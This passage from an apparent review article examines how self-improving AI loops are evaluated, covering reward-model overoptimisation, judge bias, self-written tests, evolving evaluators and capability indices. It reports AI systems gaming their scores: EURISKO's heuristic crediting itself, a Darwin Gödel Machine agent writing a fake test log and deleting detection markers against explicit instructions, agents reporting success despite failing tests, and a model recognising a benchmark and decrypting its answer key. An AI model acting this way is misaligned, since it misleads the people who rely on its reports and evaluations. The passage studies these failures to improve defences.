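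Later work reached the same main finding and also examined the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the paper's theoretical model, the KL divergence that a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data permits more optimisation, with steeply diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

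Aouad and colleagues also cite research showing the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In other work they cite, researchers reduced the damage by combining several reward models or by scoring answers pessimistically.

In these experiments, the gold model's scores define the goal exactly, so the experiments leave out the error that arises because human ratings can differ from what people really want. The constants also come from single answers to prompts, so they cannot be used to predict when the true performance of an agent that rewrites its own code would peak. A developer can stop at the peak only by measuring true performance separately.

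### Gamed scores in real improvement loops

An early case comes from EURISKO, Lenat's program that modified its own rules of thumb, or heuristics. Each heuristic had a Worth of up to 1,000, meant to reflect how useful it had been. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see what it did that was so good, and the high score made him suspicious. He monitored it closely and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The score measured credit for discoveries rather than the discoveries Lenat wanted.

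*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the system it co-developed, describes how an agent in the system wrote a fake log of unit tests running and passing. The agent had never run the tests, but it later read the log and concluded that its changes had been tested. Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking, but the benchmark's own tests determined the agent's score, so the fake log seems mainly to have misled the agent.

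A clearer case comes from a follow-up experiment, in which the researchers asked the system to reduce these false reports and scored it with a function that used special markers to detect them. Many of the resulting agents did address the problem, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite explicit instructions to leave them alone. The function measured whether it could detect a fake tool call, whereas the researchers wanted agents that actually used their tools. They discovered this because the archive records every code change. Zhang and colleagues found that such hacking was more frequent when they did not hide the scoring functions from the system.

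### The robot that passed its tests

The most detailed record of a self-improvement loop going wrong comes from robotics. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents based on OpenAI models rewrite a simulated robot's skills for 123 rounds over several weeks. The target task was putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. Each proposed change first had to fix a recorded failure on replay. It was then compared with the old version on new scenes and on a separate held-out task. The loop accepted 57 changes, but the robot failed the fridge task in all 486 attempts.

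The problem arose partly because the human-written evaluators modelled the physical world incorrectly. One treated any point within a sphere around the base of the arm as reachable. The approach skill learned to park the robot so that the target lay on the surface of this sphere, and in hundreds of recorded successes the target was within a millimetre of the surface. The arm then could not reach the target. Wang does not consider this cheating, since the agent did exactly what it was told.

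Weak acceptance tests also let changes through. The rule required no improvement on fresh scenes if the old version already handled them perfectly. About two dozen changes were accepted this way after passing a replay of the same failures the agent had studied while writing them. One change, meant to help the robot find the top shelf, passed every test in round 36, but the problem returned after the robot's programs and viewpoints shifted.

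Other changes were real improvements that made no visible difference to the task. If a change improves step j and leaves the other steps alone, then

gain in task success = P(reaching step j) × gain at step j × P(completing all later steps)

Suppose the robot has a 70% chance of completing each of the fifteen steps it reaches, and a change raises that chance to 90% for the fifth step. The robot reaches the fifth step in 24% of attempts and, after completing it, finishes the remaining ten only 3% of the time. The change therefore raises the task success rate by about 0.14 percentage points. Late in Wang's run, an improvement in grasping won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the robot never completed the task in the next five rounds.

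The step-level tests measured whether individual skills worked, but Wang's goal was to get the condiments onto the shelf. The loop also ran the whole task in every round, and the repeated failures made the gap between the tests and the goal obvious. Finding the causes took far longer, and people made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every accepted change.

Even success on a whole task can be misleading. The only task the robot ever completed was moving an object into a sink, and most of those successes were accidents in which the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object fell in. A loop that rewarded these successes would have mostly reinforced luck.

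Another robotics system tested every candidate as a complete task program before adopting it. *ReSkill* (2026) reports that average success across ten tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2%, although this was measured on the same fixed layouts that guided development. Its step-level checks also missed 24 of the 26 failures late in development on a task of putting away tools. The contrast between the two systems fits Wang's diagnosis, but they worked on different tasks, so it does not prove that whole-task testing made the difference.

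### Leaked, familiar and recognisable tests

A language model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions or answers. The effect of this contamination depends on what the loop changes. If the loop edits only the harness, the old and new versions use the same model, so memorised answers tend to raise both scores. If the loop retrains the model, the new version may learn from recent web pages that discuss the benchmark, and part of its apparent gain then comes from recall.

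Loops can also leak tests in more ordinary ways. Wang's agents worked in restricted containers, but the containers only began hiding the held-out task and the run's own files in round 74.

An agent with web access can find a test's answers while taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports eleven such cases in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On nine questions, the model came across leaked answers. On the other two, it searched at length without success, suspected that it was taking a test and worked out which one, then found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. Eleven questions hardly affect the overall score, but the two decrypted answers show that encryption is weak protection against a capable agent with the tools to undo it.

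A system that recognises a test might also behave differently during it, perhaps by checking its work more carefully or following rules more strictly. The score would then overstate performance in ordinary use, even if the test tasks were a perfect random sample of ordinary tasks. New tasks would not expose the difference if they looked as artificial as the old ones. In principle, an improvement loop could make the problem worse, because it would keep a change that helps the system recognise tests if that change raised the development score. Comparing test results with samples of real use is a more direct check, though it requires some way to grade that use.

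A system can become tuned to a particular benchmark without seeing leaked answers or recognising that it is being tested. Zhang and colleagues published the code changes that produced their best SWE-bench agent. One change makes the agent reject any solution that edits only test files, reset the repository and try again, up to three attempts in all, with an added instruction to change the main source files. This makes sense on SWE-bench, where the tasks require fixing faults in the source code. But if a user asked the same agent to write missing tests, it would discard correct work twice. The change improves the agent on the benchmark's tasks, so only an audit with other kinds of tasks would reveal the problem.

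### What the defences leave open

Hidden tests prevent an agent from copying the expected answers, but many studies still don't use them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 60% of 90 studies of recursive self-improvement evaluated their systems on tasks that had played no part in selection. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the share was 45%. Hidden tasks also don't correct a faulty grader. New scenes would not have exposed the error in Wang's reachability evaluator, because it would have applied the same sphere to them.

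Hidden tests are also an imperfect way to detect cheating. When Gabor and colleagues compared them with a model judge used to detect reward hacking, the judge was highly effective in clear cases and the hidden tests added little. A program can fail a hidden test because it contains copied answers or because it has an ordinary bug, and the failure alone does not show which.

Regularly replacing test items limits both leaks and over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that developers split the optimisation into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh human feedback at each stage. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds βd ln k to the final true reward. Retraining the reward model does not reduce the ordinary noise in each new version, and the formula must stop holding once the stages become very short.

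New items can also help the improver learn. Wang's loop reused four starting scenes per task, and for more than a dozen rounds the robot's attempts at the fridge task were identical, so the agents kept seeing the same failures and had nothing new to learn from. Wang recommends keeping a fixed set of tests to catch regressions and adding new scenes in each round. But new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a fair comparison requires running both versions of the system on them.

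Developers can look for loopholes before a loop starts, for example by asking people or agents to get a high score without doing the task. EURISKO's record in a war game suggests how much such a search can miss. Players designed fleets of spaceships within a budget, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that about 20 huge ships would be best. EURISKO, with Lenat pruning its ideas, found a fleet of 96 mostly small, slow and heavily armoured ships, and won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet that exploited different ones. The loopholes were no problem for Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but somebody who wanted insights into real naval design would have learned very little from the score.

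The last defence is to put the evaluator where the system cannot edit it. After H59, Lenat moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of EURISKO could not modify, because the program's heuristics could otherwise rewrite any safeguard he added. The protection must also cover the evidence that the evaluator uses. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent got its perfect score by deleting markers, without changing the scoring function.

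A protected evaluator can still be wrong. Wang's agents could not change the harness, but their skills still exploited its errors. Locking it also prevented the agents from repairing faults they had found. When an agent declined to change a skill and explained why, it often pointed to a real bug in the harness. Wang suggests letting agents propose repairs to the evaluator, then replaying past decisions under each proposed repair to see which decisions would change and why. This would use the agents' knowledge of the evaluator's faults, but it would also give them a way to influence their own grades, so the final decision on a repair would need a check they do not control.

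## Can AI systems judge their own improvement?

A developer can run a program against tests, but no script can check whether an essay is persuasive or a research paper deserves publication. People can, but they are too slow and expensive for a loop that scores thousands of candidates. Many loops therefore use a model judge, a language model or learned scorer that evaluates the work. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 34 relied at least partly on a model's judgment to choose changes, and in 20 of these the system judged its own work. Audits often depend on models too. Among 25 studies with open-ended or mixed tasks, only one used human raters alone.

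Model judges have known biases. When they compare two answers, they may favour one because of its position in the prompt. They also tend to favour longer answers and text they generated. Position bias is the easiest to detect, since a developer can swap the answers and see whether the verdict changes. Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI reviewer treated its own model's writing. The reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written research papers it was given, half of which had been accepted in reality. It accepted 64% to 86% of the papers by AI writers that ran on the same model, GPT-5.5. No people rated the AI papers, so part of the difference could reflect quality. But another reviewer, which used the same model with a prompt from Sakana AI, accepted 13% of the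 human papers and at most 5% of the AI ones. A model's preference for its own writing therefore seems to depend heavily on its instructions.

### When the audit shares the judge's bias

A loop that optimises a judge's score selects for the judge's biases along with real quality. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out how much of this reaches an audit. They split the development judge's error on a candidate c into a systematic bias b(c) and random noise. The audit grader's error is λ × b(c) plus noise of its own. The coefficient λ is 0 if the audit grader's errors have nothing to do with the judge's bias, and 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way. Provided that the audit's own noise averages zero for every system the loop might select,

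expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × expected growth in b

The growth in the judge's bias is its bias towards the final system minus its bias towards the first, so a bias that favours both equally cancels out.

Suppose a loop improves an agent that writes reports, and the true quality of its reports rises from 50 to 52 points out of 100. The development judge gives higher scores to reports with a confident tone. It overrates the first agent by 3 points and the last by 18, so the development score rises by 17 points. The developer then runs an audit on fresh tasks, using a grader with 60% of the development judge's bias (λ = 0.6). This grader overrates the first agent by 1.8 points and the last by 10.8, so the audit score rises by 11 points, of which 9 are bias. If true quality had fallen by 2 points instead, the audit score would still have risen by 7.

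The excess can also build up over a run. Suppose that λ is not negative, no change lowers the bias, and each accepted change raises it by at least δ. The audit then overstates the gain by at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes. In the example, 30 changes that each added half a point of bias would account for the whole 9 points.

Many developers would try to avoid this by auditing with a model from another family, such as Llama in place of Qwen. That may lower λ but does not guarantee it is zero, because two models from different companies can both mistake a fluent, confident answer for a correct one. The same model can also have a lower λ under a different prompt. The only way to estimate λ is to compare the audit grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable check, a fixed set of labelled examples or a panel of experts whose agreement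 is known. Open-ended tasks often have no such reference, which is why the loop uses a model judge.

### More convincing, no more correct

Mathematics problems have known correct answers, so they can show what happens when a model is trained on its own judgments of its answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used grade-school word problems and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct one. Training then made it more likely to produce answers like those it had accepted and less likely to produce answers like those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step thinking when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy low.

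After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the model's answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6%. The share that matched the correct answer, which the judge never saw, went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. Length bias does not explain it, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before. These answers were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic.

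Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Zhou's error rates for one run imply that the model's own judge would have reported a gain of about 20 points, Google's Gemma a gain of about 12, and Meta's Llama a gain of about 5, although accuracy had not risen. That puts λ at roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama. A larger Qwen model comes out at about 0.75, so changing the judge's family helped more than changing its size, but neither eliminated the false gain. A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. Training the model against the panel's verdict made the problem worse, because the model learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted.

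Zhou's remedy is to make the judge answer the question itself before assessing the given answer. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the result, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate.

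Having the judge write its own solution first works only if it can solve the problem and the answer can be matched exactly. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the questions. In a test on programming problems, judges picked the best of 16 programs. Writing a solution first reduced one judge's overstatement of the pass rate from 38 percentage points to 23, but it increased the overstatement of the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, from 59 points to 64. The method is therefore weakest on problems at the limit of what models can do, where a self-improving system would need it most.

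The danger also depends on how often the model is wrong. If A is its true accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

judge's pass rate − A = (1 − A) × F − A × M

The gap can never exceed 1 − A, so higher accuracy leaves less room for inflation. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. Low accuracy did not always lead to inflation, which appeared in three of five runs with Gemma as both model and judge.

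A second experiment used reinforcement learning against judges of several strengths. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports no detectable rise in accuracy on 200 held-out problems under any judge, although the share of those same answers that one judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. Under weaker judges, accuracy fell, in one case to 2%.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Running code gives an objective result, but someone has to decide what the tests check. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines loops in which the agent decides. In each round, the agent sees its current program, its own tests and their output, and a record of which earlier changes the loop accepted. It then submits a new program and new tests. A separate evaluation, hidden from the agent, measures true performance. When the score on the agent's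 tests stays high while the hidden score is low, falling or unable to recover, the paper calls this a "verifier–deployment gap". The gap can arise without dishonesty, because an agent that has misunderstood the task can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 249 engineering programs that agents had submitted but that failed an independent benchmark. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption. Those checks had a λ close to 1 in the formula above.

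Weak tests are another cause. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents based on six leading models a specification and asked for a test suite. It then ran each suite on a correct program and on versions with planted faults. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, meaning the correct program passed them. But the best agent's suites caught only 55% of the faulty versions, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. The agents understood the specifications well enough to write programs that passed up to 93% of the reference tests. Their test suites, however, were often too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the faults.

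Passing such tests is only weak evidence that the work is right. *FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents add features to a program in stages, compared attempts at the same stage of the same task, some ending with a passing self-test and others with a failing one. Averaged over 161 such groups, 52.9% of the attempts with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those with a failing one. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts at coding tasks. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run had passed and the agent had reported success. In at least 43 of the 300, the agent's own output had included the name of a test that later failed in grading, and the agent had not fixed the problem.

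Yet a system can make good progress using tests written by a language model. *SpecForge* (2026) describes a coding system that uses such tests to search for better programs. Its final programs scored 93.2% on hidden tests, compared with 94.8% when the search could use the hidden tests themselves. The results are compatible because a search needs tests that usually rank a better program above a worse one, while a claim that the final program is correct needs tests that would have caught the faults it might still have. The search also runs the programs, so crashes and wrong outputs count against them.

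Self-written checks also matter after a loop has finished, because an agent will not repair a failure it does not notice. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs in five domains, along with checks that would call the agent back if something went wrong. The programs scored highly, but when the environment changed, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of the five domains. The agents could usually repair a failure once called. The strongest agent wrote much better checks after it was told that nothing else would call it back, so at least some of the weakness came from its instructions rather than a lack of ability.

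### Improving agents and evaluators together

A judge that works well at the start of a run may become useless as the agent improves. In one of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, a writing agent optimized its papers for a fixed reviewer until the reviewer accepted all 75 of its validation papers. At that point the score was no longer useful for comparing writers. The Red Queen Gödel Machine tries to prevent this by improving the evaluators during the run. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

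The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds the code for a task agent (such as a paper writer), an evaluator (such as a reviewer), and a meta-agent that can edit all of this code, including its own. The only code it cannot edit is the code that runs the search and records the scores. The search runs in periods called epochs.

During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every task agent, so all of them are held to the same standard. Meanwhile, the meta-agents produce new task agents and new evaluators. Each new evaluator is scored on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The anchor consists of real accept and reject decisions for paper reviewers, and of human marks on solutions to olympiad problems for proof graders.

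At the end of an epoch, the system compares the current evaluator with the challengers. It uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy on the anchor, the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

where S is the number of anchor examples the evaluator got right and F the number it got wrong. A challenger with 8 right out of 10 has an estimate of 0.53. A current evaluator with 70 right out of 100 has one of 0.62 and keeps its place, despite its lower raw score. Ties also go to the current evaluator. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's exact score on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the evaluator it displaces.

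When a challenger wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. The system keeps the papers and proofs, and the new evaluator regrades them if the search returns to the agents that wrote them. The system also keeps scores from executable tests, because no evaluator influenced them. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents.

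When the system replaces its evaluator, it has to grade old work again. To limit this regrading, it makes replacements less often as the run goes on. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, so with a budget of 12,288 evaluations, the system has to redo at most about 25,000 scores in total. If it could switch evaluators after every evaluation, it might have to redo as many as about 75 million.

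Iacob and colleagues also used the switches to correct the reviewers' leniency towards AI writing. When a reviewer was replaced, the AI papers it had accepted became a new test, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of those by the system's own writers. But nobody had checked whether the AI papers deserved rejection, and equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups are equally good. The reviewer was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 84% for the best reviewer from the same run without this incentive.

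### Did better evaluators produce better agents?

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search whose evaluators never changed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, their system's coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator search and 68.8% for the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simple harness. The difference between the two searches was only two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, they scored 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, though the new system used fewer tokens.

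In both cases the benchmark's own tests also guided the search, and the evaluator was an additional code reviewer. It is doubtful that the DeepSWE reviewer contributed much. The search replaced it eleven times, and the best coding agent appeared after the third replacement. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Only the last could tell good patches from bad to any useful degree, accepting 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones. It was introduced too late to have helped produce the best agent.

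The difference is much larger in paper writing. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, but the advantage remains without it, at about 44% to about 26%. It is less clear what the advantage means, because one reviewer accepted 5% of the evolved writer's 100 papers while another accepted 86% of the same papers, and no human experts read them.

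A hand-built system still led on some measures of proof writing. Each system wrote proofs for 20 olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked the proofs out of 7.

| Measure | Evolved prover | Hand-built prover | Fixed-evaluator search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mark, all three graders | 4.33 | 4.07 | 3.73 |
| Mean mark without the system's own grader | 4.03 | 4.08 | 3.60 |
| Proofs with at least 6 marks | 61.7% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
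| Proofs with full marks | 48.3% | 55.0% | 45.0% |

The evolved prover's lead in the mean mark came from nearly complete proofs and from the grader that had evolved alongside it. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the evolved prover's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the hand-built prover's proofs. This pattern would be expected if the evolved prover had learned to write the kind of proofs its own grader marked highly. However, there were 20 problems and the standard errors were about 0.4 marks, so none of the differences from the hand-built system is reliable.

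*J-Zero* (2026) gives some independent support for letting judges improve. It trains one model to write problems, solve them and judge the solutions. The model's scores on benchmarks with checkable answers rose through all ten rounds, by 9.5 points in total, whereas two earlier self-play methods peaked in the second round. Whether those answers are correct does not depend on the judge, so the gain cannot come from the judge becoming more lenient.

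### What happens when the standard changes

The anchor keeps the Red Queen Gödel Machine's evaluators from drifting, but it also limits them to what the fixed ground truth can already measure, as Iacob and colleagues concede in a plain-language account of the system. A reviewer selected for agreement with past conference decisions will learn what those decisions rewarded, including their mistakes. This selection does not favour reviewers that recognise good papers of a kind the conferences rejected. Iacob and colleagues propose adding objectives and keeping the anchor as a guardrail, as they did with the AI papers, but the anchor cannot show whether an added objective is a good one.

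Anchors also contain existing work, while the evaluator has to grade whatever the agents produce next. An evaluator that is highly accurate on anchors may not be as accurate on new work, especially if the agents are optimising against the evaluator. Iacob and colleagues could check this on DeepSWE because every patch also had a test result. For papers and proofs, the same check would require human graders.

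Changing the evaluator also makes it hard to compare scores from before and after the change. Suppose a reviewer accepts 70% of the papers by version 5 of a writer, and its stricter successor accepts 60% of the papers by version 9. We can't tell from these rates whether the writer got better or worse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a fixed anchor makes the evaluators comparable with one another, but not the outputs they grade. Iacob and colleagues therefore don't use the search scores to name an overall best writer or prover. They pick the best one in each epoch, then have the same panel grade them all.

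The general solution is to save old versions of the system and its evaluator, then have the old and new evaluators each grade the old and new systems. If the new reviewer accepts 45% of version 5's papers and the old one accepts 80% of version 9's, the writer has improved by either standard. If the reviewers disagree about which version is better, somebody has to decide which standard to trust, and the scores alone are not enough to decide that. Of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 14 let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed external reference for the changes.

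## Can ability in many domains be put on one scale?

To know whether a general system has improved, a developer has to combine results from many benchmarks, but raw scores are hard to combine. Each benchmark tests a narrow range of skills and has its own scale, so a five-point gain may be large on research-level mathematics and trivial on an easy reading test. The results are also incomplete, because nobody runs every benchmark on every model.

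A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score too high for it to distinguish between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, report that most AI benchmarks become saturated within years or even months of their introduction. Very hard benchmarks, in turn, fail to distinguish between weaker systems. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Anyone who tracks progress over several years therefore has to use successive benchmarks and find a way to connect their scores.

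In theory, one measure could cover every domain. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in that environment, capped at 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate the sum, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length, so even this measure requires choosing how much each task should count.

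### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability index is a more modest solution: a single number that summarises a system's results on many existing benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic uses an internal version to track its own models. The method comes from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

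score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, the number the index reports. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

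The formula explains why the same improvement can look large on one benchmark and tiny on another. Suppose a model's capability rises from 150 to 160. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, its expected score rises from 73% to 88%. On an easier benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 110, the score rises only from 98% to 99%.

The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. This is possible because some models have scores on several benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1, and model P scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. P's capability is 10 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 10 points below that of the hard one, so the two difficulties are 20 points apart. If model Q scores 50% on the easy benchmark and model R scores 50% on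 the hard one, R is 20 points more capable than Q, even though they never took the same test. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the procedure needs several models with scores on both benchmarks.

The original fit by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many of the scores came from outside sources, which generally did not run different models in the same harness. A model's score on the index can therefore partly reflect the code around it. A developer whose loop edits only the harness would have to run each version of the harness on the benchmarks and treat it as a separate model in the fit.

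The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index of 160 therefore does not mean twice the ability of an index of 80. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

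### What the Bayesian version changed

The original procedure chose the single set of values that best fit the known scores. In 2026, Epoch replaced it with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. The published index is the average of an AI model's plausible capability values, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed to set the scale.

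The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%, the standard deviation of the actual score is

2 × s × √( μ(1 − μ) )

This shrinks near 0% and 100%, but the curve flattens there even faster, so a score near either end says little about capability. Dividing the noise by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate error in a capability estimate from one benchmark:

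2 × s / ( α × √( μ(1 − μ) ) )

With s = 0.1, the error for a model with a capability of 150 is about 4.5 index points on the benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and about 15 points on the one with a difficulty of 110. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* uses slope, difficulty and noise in the same way to plot where on the scale each benchmark is most informative. The index therefore keeps old, saturated benchmarks, which still help to place weaker models but have little influence on the estimates for frontier models.

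The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises the index for depending on this choice. The choice probably matters because the curve flattens near 100%. With a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% corresponds to 92 points above it. The other benchmarks in the fit limit the effect, and a model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

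New data can change a model's index even if the model has not changed, because the procedure estimates everything together. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164, while the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* gives it 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A developer comparing two versions of a system should take both numbers from the same fit. Otherwise, a revision of the scale could be mistaken for an improvement in the system.

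### Is there one general ability?

The formula assumes that a single number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues concede that this is not strictly true and say they chose it for simplicity. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained 81% of the variation on average. It would predict individual benchmark scores badly if ability in mathematics had nothing to do with ability in coding.

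The benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and it was nearly as high across categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within them. The median correlation with the index was 0.90, but this is weaker evidence because each of these benchmarks helps determine the index.

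Part of the agreement between benchmarks reflects the passage of time. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so two benchmarks that both cover those years will correlate strongly even if they measure quite different things. Benchmarks can disagree more when the models span a shorter period. Epoch gives the example of Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024. A developer choosing between two versions made a day apart is comparing a far narrower range, and correlations across years of models are little evidence of how well benchmarks would agree on that choice.

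Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what remains after the common factor is removed. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation among models. The largest component had positive weights on every benchmark listed and accounted for about half the variation. Half is a lot for one component, but many scores were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps using the most similar results available. This may have made the data look somewhat more orderly than they are.

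The next component was only borderline significant compared with randomly generated data. It had positive weights on benchmarks in which an agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The article calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The original index had shown a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images.

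A single scale fails more clearly when it includes people as well as models. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models show the reverse. One ability score per test-taker cannot reproduce both patterns. A 2026 extension of the index therefore gives each test-taker four scores, which its developers labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability score did.

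The need for more than one ability is more certain than the choice of these four. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the developers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The fourth ability is also estimated mainly from old benchmarks that nobody has run on the newest models.

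Epoch now publishes separate indices for some domains. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra had a general index of 166, a mathematics index of 170 and a software engineering index of 164. The mathematics figure means that the model did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general index of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind on the general index but three points ahead in software engineering. The general index would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for a developer who wants a system to improve its own code.

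### Would a new kind of change improve everything?

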